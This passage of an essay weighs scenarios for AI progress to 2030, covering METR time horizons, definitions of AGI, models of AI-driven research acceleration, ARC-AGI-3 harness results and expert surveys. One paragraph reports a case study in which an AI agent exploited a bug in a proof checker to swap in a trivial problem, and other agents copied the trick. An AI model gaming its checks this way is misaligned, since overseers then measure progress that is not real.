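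METR disagrees with the conclusion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it, so the measure does track difficulty. Witkin's objection casts more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the trend. If real tasks are always ten times harder than METR's, the horizon for real work is ten times shorter but doubles just as fast. The objection would undermine the trend too only if the gap were growing.

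Naam claims the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff, he estimates that AI is 80% reliable at real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the ECI gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of real tasks AI could do reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

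Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it can be up to ten times as fast. A task that OpenAI's staff would finish in 16 minutes might therefore count as well over two hours on METR's scale, which would leave a gap of only about threefold. The slow growth is harder to explain away. Researchers may be giving agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some progress, but four months of data from one company are too little to tell.

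Reliability also seems to fall more slowly with task length in real work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon is somewhere near that range, about ten times Naam's figure for the 80% horizon. On METR's suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is only four times its 80% horizon. Success at OpenAI therefore depends less on task length and more on other factors, such as whether the request was clear or the right information was available. Longer time horizons might not fix failures with those causes.

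### The case for exponential gains without AGI

The exponential scenario assumes that AI can keep improving very quickly at some kinds of work and still fall short of people at others. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for roughly this kind of future. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that after AI methods improve, companies still have to build products from them and people have to reorganise their work, and that better models don't remove the limits on how fast either can happen.

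Much of that argument concerns adoption, which can lag even after AGI arrives, but part of it concerns capability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge a job requires is unwritten, and that AI can acquire it only through experience in real organisations, where mistakes can do serious harm and feedback is slow. If so, benchmark scores could keep rising while the ability to do whole jobs improves only as fast as AI gains that experience.

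Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares a frontier model to a consultant you can hire only once. Each new consultant can read its predecessors' notes, but does a limited amount of work before another replaces it. After a year in a job, an employee has learned which files are out of date and which customers will complain, often without writing any of it down. A machine that couldn't learn this way could be superb at self-contained tasks but unable to do most jobs for long.

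Models may also be weak at open-ended work. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

Meanwhile, models have made striking progress on work that a computer can check. Mowshowitz writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for over a century, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, the same generation of models can solve such a problem and still fail to design a useful test of AI. The exponential scenario predicts this combination, at least for now.

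In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's chart, which uses a 50% success rate, doesn't address reliable performance, and that there is no data for 95% or 99%. He also points out that the chart covers only software, and that recent gains may owe much to conventional tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models.

We can use METR's curve to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. For 99% success, (L/H)ᵇ must equal 1/99. With b at 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes, and the 95% horizon is about 50 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 10-minute figure is therefore only a rough estimate, but it supports Marcus's point that a model with a 16-hour horizon is far from being able to do 16 hours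 of work dependably.

It also shows the limit of Marcus's objection. The 99% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 99, or 6.6 doublings. If the curve keeps its shape and the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length a little over two years after they reach 50%. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, which is consistent with this. Requiring higher reliability would then delay the exponential but not stop it. Marcus would need to show that the last few percent of failures have a different cause that doesn't shrink as models improve. The OpenAI data provide some evidence of this but don't prove it.

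The gap in robotics might last longer. In METR's comparison of domains, the time horizon for self-driving cars doubled every 20 months. Over five years, that is three doublings, or 8-fold growth, while a four-month doubling time gives 15 doublings, or more than 32,000-fold growth. At these rates, driving and programming would both improve exponentially, but the gap between them would widen every year.

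But slow progress at one physical task may not carry over to others. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it never trained for. On RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic's own results in simulation are modest evidence about real kitchens and building sites, but they make it less safe to assume that robotics will stay on its own slow trend. Some definitions of AGI also don't require robots.

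### Does an exponential always reach AGI?

There is a simple argument against the exponential scenario as a lasting state. If a quantity starts at H and doubles every d months, it reaches any fixed threshold X after

t = d × log₂(X/H)

months. The logarithm grows so slowly that even an enormous gap buys little time. A thousandfold shortfall is ten doublings, which take 40 months at the four-month rate and less than six years at the seven-month rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, but if they all keep doubling at a similar rate, the weakest ones reach any given level only a few years after the strongest.

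This argument does not rule out the exponential scenario if the scenario has an end date. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the time horizon would grow about 4,000-fold with a four-month doubling time, 116-fold with seven months and 5-fold with 20. AGI would not arrive by then if some ability it requires falls short by more than that ability can improve in the period. A tenfold shortfall is enough if the ability improves as slowly as driving did, but the shortfall has to be vast if it improves as fast as programming. Few people who expect the exponential scenario have argued for a shortfall that large.

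Progress could stay exponential indefinitely without AGI only if some necessary ability never improved along with the rest. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 to reading METR's trend as a countdown to AGI. The objection is sound, though limited. Models could pass every mark on METR's chart of self-contained software tasks and still be unable to learn a job, so a threshold on that chart isn't the same as a threshold for replacing most workers.

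If models never become able to learn, growth in their time horizon should eventually slow, turning the exponential scenario into one of slow gains. METR's long tasks are coherent work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A person who spends six months on such work learns constantly, and a model that couldn't learn would presumably start to fail as tasks grew longer. Growth could stay exponential if good notes were an adequate substitute for learning, but then it's hard to see why they wouldn't also work in an ordinary job.

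Exponential growth without AGI is therefore most credible over a few years, with large gaps in AI's abilities that are closing slowly. It may also be hard to tell when AI has become AGI. Mollick, whose book treated exponential growth and the arrival of a "machine god" as separate futures, has called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

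## What would AGI require, and how close is it?

How close AI is to AGI depends heavily on the definition. Some definitions compare a machine with an ordinary adult, and others with top professionals in every field. Some require a robot, and some require the machine to work without supervision. AI could meet an easy definition years before it meets a hard one.

### What the definitions ask for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns results rather than methods, but it doesn't specify how to count the work. A lot of paid work is physical, so AI that could do every office job might or might not cover "most" work, depending on whether we count jobs, hours or wages.

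The OECD's AGI variant requires human-level scores on all nine of its abilities, two of which involve robots. The definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, has no physical test but sets a higher standard of skill. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Every" is much harder to meet than OpenAI's "most", because a single profession in which AI lags could delay AGI for years.

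People often cite two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus as AGI forecasts. The first, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can pass a text-based imitation test, solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The second, stronger question requires a system that can pass a two-hour imitation test with adversarial judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car. Neither question requires the system to be able to do a job, and software that could replace every accountant would still not meet the stronger question's criteria if no robot could assemble the car.

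Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They count a system as AGI if it reaches roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

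| Definition | Human comparison | Breadth | Robot needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People in general | Most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| OECD variant | Roughly human level | All nine abilities | Yes |
| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| Metaculus, weak question | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | No |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | Yes |
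| Genewein and colleagues | Median person | Most cognitive tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No |

On this test, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what one has learned.

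A score of 57% doesn't mean that AI is 57% of the way to AGI. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate the other 43 points would take about three and a half years. But that assumes AI will soon gain 10 points on memory storage, where it had gained nothing. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory would still earn nine points, even though it's doubtful that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average for a similar reason. If we multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero. These objections affect the partial scores but not the 100% threshold, which no system can reach with a zero anywhere.

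*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomy and doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough to meet the threshold. A model could therefore score 100% and still need someone to tell it what to do next, in which case it wouldn't meet OpenAI's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous".

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

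In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how much a verdict on AGI can depend on test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

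ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

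OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the test's ceiling, citing the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

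Part of the apparent leap came from comparing different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, still an eightfold gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found in July that preserving reasoning and condensing histories greatly improved Sol's score. Using the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

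I think the higher score is the better guide to what AI can do, because customers use a model together with its software. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. The size of the gap shows that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had already worked out.

Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss than its score. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. On this test, at least, Astra learned unfamiliar rules from less experience than people did. The run cost about $17,000 in computing, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 a game.

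### What is still missing

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current training methods, which freeze a model before its release, aren't enough for AGI, even if the model gets extra time to think. They list several missing capabilities, including much longer working memory, continual learning, and reliable decisions in environments that respond to the model's actions.

Many researchers are already working on these problems, so Genewein and colleagues treat solving them as an extension of current methods. A completely new kind of model would be a bigger change, and they consider its arrival nearly impossible to forecast. Past rates of progress are some guide to when developers will close the gaps to AGI if extensions are enough, but a poor guide if a new kind of model is needed.

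Notes might partly substitute for continual learning. While playing a game, Astra invented a shorthand to record objects, rules and unfinished plans, and it used these notes to continue. But a game is short and its rules stay the same, unlike most jobs.

### AI that does AI research

AGI could arrive much sooner if AI did the research needed to fill these gaps. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that some use the term whenever AI's abilities help improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

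*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a narrower term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. For the same reason, the mathematician I. J. Good was too confident when he argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

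A simple model shows what it depends on. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far. Suppose that

S = Rʳ,

where r is the return to research. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that doubling S doubles the amount of research done each month.

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so it does that research twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, relative to the previous one, is

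2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it.

In this model, the OECD's accelerating path, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, requires an r of about 1.18. Its slowing path, where each doubling takes 30% longer, requires an r of about 0.73. These values are illustrative, because the OECD's rule describes time horizons, not software efficiency. Still, a fairly small difference in r can separate slow gains from runaway growth.

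### When experiments need chips

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips by itself. If research speed depends equally on software and on computing for experiments, and the supply of computing is fixed, doubling S makes research only √2 times as fast, so the ratio becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2).

| Return to research, r | Time for each doubling relative to the last, no computing limit | The same, with fixed computing that counts for half |
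|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With this limit, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If r is 1.18, each doubling takes 27% longer than the one before, rather than 10% less time as it did without the limit.

Half may be too high a share for software. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies minimise their costs, each input's influence on research equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI replaced only that third, r would have to exceed 3. However, this calculation assumes that better researchers can't make much better use of the same chips, and attempts to measure how well labour can replace computing have been inconclusive.

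The supply of computing isn't fixed in practice. If it grows at a steady rate and r is 1, software in this model eventually improves at the same rate. If computing tripled every year, for example, software would also become three times as efficient each year, which would be exponential progress without a runaway. Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips, so the growth of computing may depend on how good AI becomes.

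Progress can also come in spurts. If a training process has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage became infinitely efficient, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. An outsider who saw the early gains might mistake them for the start of an intelligence explosion.

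### How much research does AI do now?

AI companies publish most of the available evidence about their own use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. It also reports that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But AI makes code easier to write, so progress almost certainly didn't rise as much.

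Anthropic also compared its models' choices with those of human researchers in real research decisions. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is more informative than lines of code because people expected choosing what to try next to be among the hardest parts of research for AI. Anthropic staff surveyed estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

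OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't show how much agents speed up research. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

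The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, gives a more direct comparison. In 82 steps, contributors made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised. At the human rate, that budget would buy a gain of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

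*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can quickly clear the fruit within its reach, but the fruit higher up still needs someone taller. If this is right, each new model should bring a burst of improvements that soon ends, and a company's progress will depend on how much higher the next model can reach. The speedrun result is consistent with this, though the models METR tested are older than Astra.

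### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI already contributes enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They first put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments had all roughly tripled each year.

They then measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, a one-point gain on the index took about 15% more effective computing, which can come from more chips or better algorithms. To keep the acceleration going, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the improvement will produce less progress than it required.

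Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

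This conclusion is fragile. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though they cover different scales and parts of training. If the growth of research inputs is held at threefold, these estimates would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1, which covers all three cases in the simple model. At the tenfold rate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

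A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed progress up a lot. If each gain produces a further gain 60% as large, as 9% against 15% implies, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the original gain. This may explain how METR could later find that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attribute most of the change to AI. A twofold speed-up doesn't by itself show that speed will double again.

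The loop could also become strong only in subjects where answers are easy to check. AI would then get much better at making algorithms efficient, while its judgement or ability to learn a job improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would bring rapid progress on most benchmarks without necessarily bringing AGI, though a narrow system might discover a better way for models to learn.

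### Why some expect AGI soon

The main argument for AGI soon is that AI systems doing research will be numerous and fast enough to solve whatever problems remain. Amodei says AI's growing ability to build its successors has already sped up progress drastically. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, AI automates programming, then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything else. On this view, today's lack of continual learning is another research problem that AI can help solve.

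Figures from Genewein and colleagues support part of this argument. They conservatively estimate that effective computing, which combines more spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold over decades. If AI could do the same work, its developers could run 18 times as many copies at the same cost after little more than a year. The copies would still have to wait for experiments, so this would help most where thinking is the bottleneck.

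The argument also depends on a reliable way to tell good research from bad. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. If a company automated its research and its checks had a similar flaw, it could measure rapid progress while making very little.

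### Why others doubt it

Some critics think current models are the wrong starting point. LeCun argues that systems trained to predict text lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan properly, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry they call the abstraction barrier. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's models may similarly be limited to recombining concepts people have already found.

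This is a serious objection to claims about superintelligence but a weaker one to claims about AGI. Most educated adults never invent a new scientific concept, so a definition of AGI based on what they can do doesn't require it. To defend his point about planning, LeCun also has to explain how Astra built working models of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and planned with them, though those games are far simpler than a kitchen.

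Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with conventional, rule-based software. Astra's results partly support him, because it wrote its own search programs, planners and game models when ARC Prize let it run code. But since the model wrote these tools itself, his argument may be a better guide to how AGI will work than to how far away it is. Marcus also co-authored the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, so his dispute with more optimistic researchers isn't simply about what AGI means.

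Other doubts concern the research loop. Cunningham and Shetty list Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, among those who say AI has so far made only the easier advances in research. Karpathy has also argued that agents can't yet replace employees because they don't learn continually. Naam cites evidence from staff at OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than its benchmarks imply. If he is right, the loop is weaker than benchmark scores or spending on agents suggest.

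The two sides disagree most about whether AI can help find the missing abilities before it has them. An AI researcher that can't remember last month's failed experiments is at a disadvantage, but a company can run thousands of such researchers and store their results for the next model. The best test would be whether AI can find, without people choosing the direction, a method that makes models better at learning. The speedrun doesn't test this, because it rewards making a known process faster.

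### Would progress stop at human level?

AI may continue to advance beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as individual ones. Even if no single system got any smarter, developers could run millions of copies, speed them up, and let them share everything they learned. They cite an estimate that the number of AI workers companies can run grows about 25-fold a year.

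It is less clear how much smarter a group would be than its members. Human organisations benefit from people with different training and experience, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A million copies could process insurance claims a million times as fast as one, but they might all get stuck at the same step of a hard proof.

There is also no obvious reason for limits on money, chips or data to stop progress exactly at human level. They could stop it well below AGI or well above it. The abstraction barrier is the main exception, because a system that learns from human work might stall near the level of the people who produced it. Even then, a developer would have a machine as capable as an ordinary professional and could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

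## How do surveyed experts divide their probability?

In two surveys by overlapping teams of researchers, experts on average gave the most probability to a middle scenario, in which AI improves a great deal by 2030 but doesn't surpass the best human workers. Both surveys offered three scenarios, none of which had AI stop improving, so their percentages don't translate directly into the four scenarios of stagnation, slow gains, exponential growth and AGI.

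### LEAP's three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. About 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

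In the first survey, participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. An ability counted only if AI could do the work about as reliably as a professional and cost no more than a professional's pay for the same amount of time.

| Work | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid but incremental advances with human assistants, for example in solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, and finds new cancer cures |
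| Freelance software jobs | Handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all of those that take up to 5 days | Does at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints alongside a human team | Could replace nearly the whole team | Does at least as well as any person |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
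| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a major label's | A 5-minute song as good as the labels' best | An album as good as a Grammy winner |
| Organising | Books a family holiday, and matches a good assistant on clear tasks of up to an hour | Runs projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Runs a publisher or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |
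| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do chores in any home in the world, even plumbing repairs, faster than most people |
| Factory robots | Do precise, repetitive tasks | Switch tasks without much reprogramming | Do the full range of the most dexterous work |

Participants then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress when asked in December 2030. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The average superforecaster predicted 14% for rapid, and the average member of the public predicted 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did.

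Individual experts disagreed widely. The middle half gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30%, and about a tenth gave it 50% or more. An expert's field made little difference across the survey as a whole. For questions where people gave a range, Murphy and colleagues estimated that 51% of the total variation came from disagreement between forecasters and 49% from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

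### The reasons they gave

Participants who leaned towards rapid progress mostly cited the steady gains from larger models, more data and more compute. Some added that people had repeatedly underestimated AI, or that AI might soon improve itself. One gave a 35% chance that AGI, defined as AI that can do all remote work at a cost similar to a person's, would arrive by the end of 2030.

Experts who leaned towards slow progress often thought even the moderate scenario would need a new kind of model. Other obstacles they cited were energy, the cost of compute, a lack of good training data, and the difficulty of making advanced systems reliable. Several pointed to self-driving cars, which one expert said had taken more than 15 years and $100 billion and were still expanding slowly.

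Participants agreed more on robotics than on any other limit. One roboticist expected sensors and communication delays to hold robots back however good their "brain" became. Another participant expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics. The survey could record that view only as a single overall judgement.

Some of the disagreement was about labels. Two participants extrapolated METR's time horizons and reached nearly the same conclusion, that by about 2030 AI would do work that takes people weeks or months, but one called this moderate progress and the other called it rapid.

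### A second survey, with economists

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used very similar scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked each person for the probability of each scenario and checked that the three answers added up to 100%. The table gives each group's average, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

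| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% (17–60%) | 47% (32–65%) | 14% (7–20%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 38% (17–60%) | (30–60%) | (5–20%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% (30–66%) | 42% (30–55%) | 13% (5–15%) |
| Public | 401 | 41% (20–60%) | 41% (30–55%) | 18% (5–25%) |

The AI experts, who worked at AI companies or in AI policy, gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%. All four groups considered rapid progress the least likely scenario.

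The groups' average probabilities for slow progress are within 7 percentage points of each other, but the middle half of economists' answers spans 43 points. It is therefore hard to predict someone's forecast from whether they are an economist or a superforecaster. Most economists gave rapid progress some probability, so their 14% average is not the share of economists who expect it.

The sample is also small and probably unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3%, finished a survey that took eight hours on average. They then excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region. They didn't reweight the other groups' answers, and reweighting the economists' answers can't correct for other differences,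 such as a stronger interest in AI.

These respondents expected AI to become much more capable, but they did not expect an economic boom. In every group, the median forecast for American economic growth to 2030 was 2.4–2.5% a year, close to the current rate. The median economist expected only 3.3% even if AI progress was rapid. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure. So a forecast of ordinary growth is poor evidence that the forecaster expects AI to stall.

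### Why 23% was not a probability

LEAP's participants predicted a share of votes, which isn't the same as a probability. But when Murphy and colleagues first published the results, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, used the same wording, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure for rapid progress as the experts' odds.

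Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard pointed out that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't the same as giving them a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be certain that 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and so expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

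The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

So an expert who believes the chance is 23% should answer 36%. This also depends on the institute's use of squared error to score answers, which rewards predicting the average. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because that is by far the more likely of the two results.

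We can also reverse the calculation to find what an answer of 23% implies. Let s be the predicted share, a the share that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The expert's probability of rapid progress is then

p = (s − b)/(a − b).

If s is 23% and a is 90%, p is about 4% when b is 20%, 16% when b is 10%, and 26% when b is zero. The published average could therefore reflect very different beliefs about AI, depending on how much the experts trust the panel.

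Few participants probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misread the question. If most participants instead gave their probability of each scenario, the original report was roughly right by accident, but nobody knows how many did.

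Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a panel vote gives the institute a result it can score. Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, and argued that asking Bob what his peers will say is more useful than asking for his own view. titotal agreed that scoring matters but replied that one question can't separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. titotal thought it would be better to ask for the probability directly and add a second question that can be scored.

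Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but the affected question was one of only a few, out of 18, about AI progress in general. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

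The economists' survey avoids part of this problem because its respondents gave probabilities. But they still had to imagine a panel of experts judging the outcome, so any who distrusted the panel might have adjusted their answers. The change of wording may not have mattered much, since superforecasters averaged 14% for rapid progress in LEAP and 13% in the later survey. This is weak evidence, because the surveys took place months apart and may have included different people.

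### Where did stagnation go?

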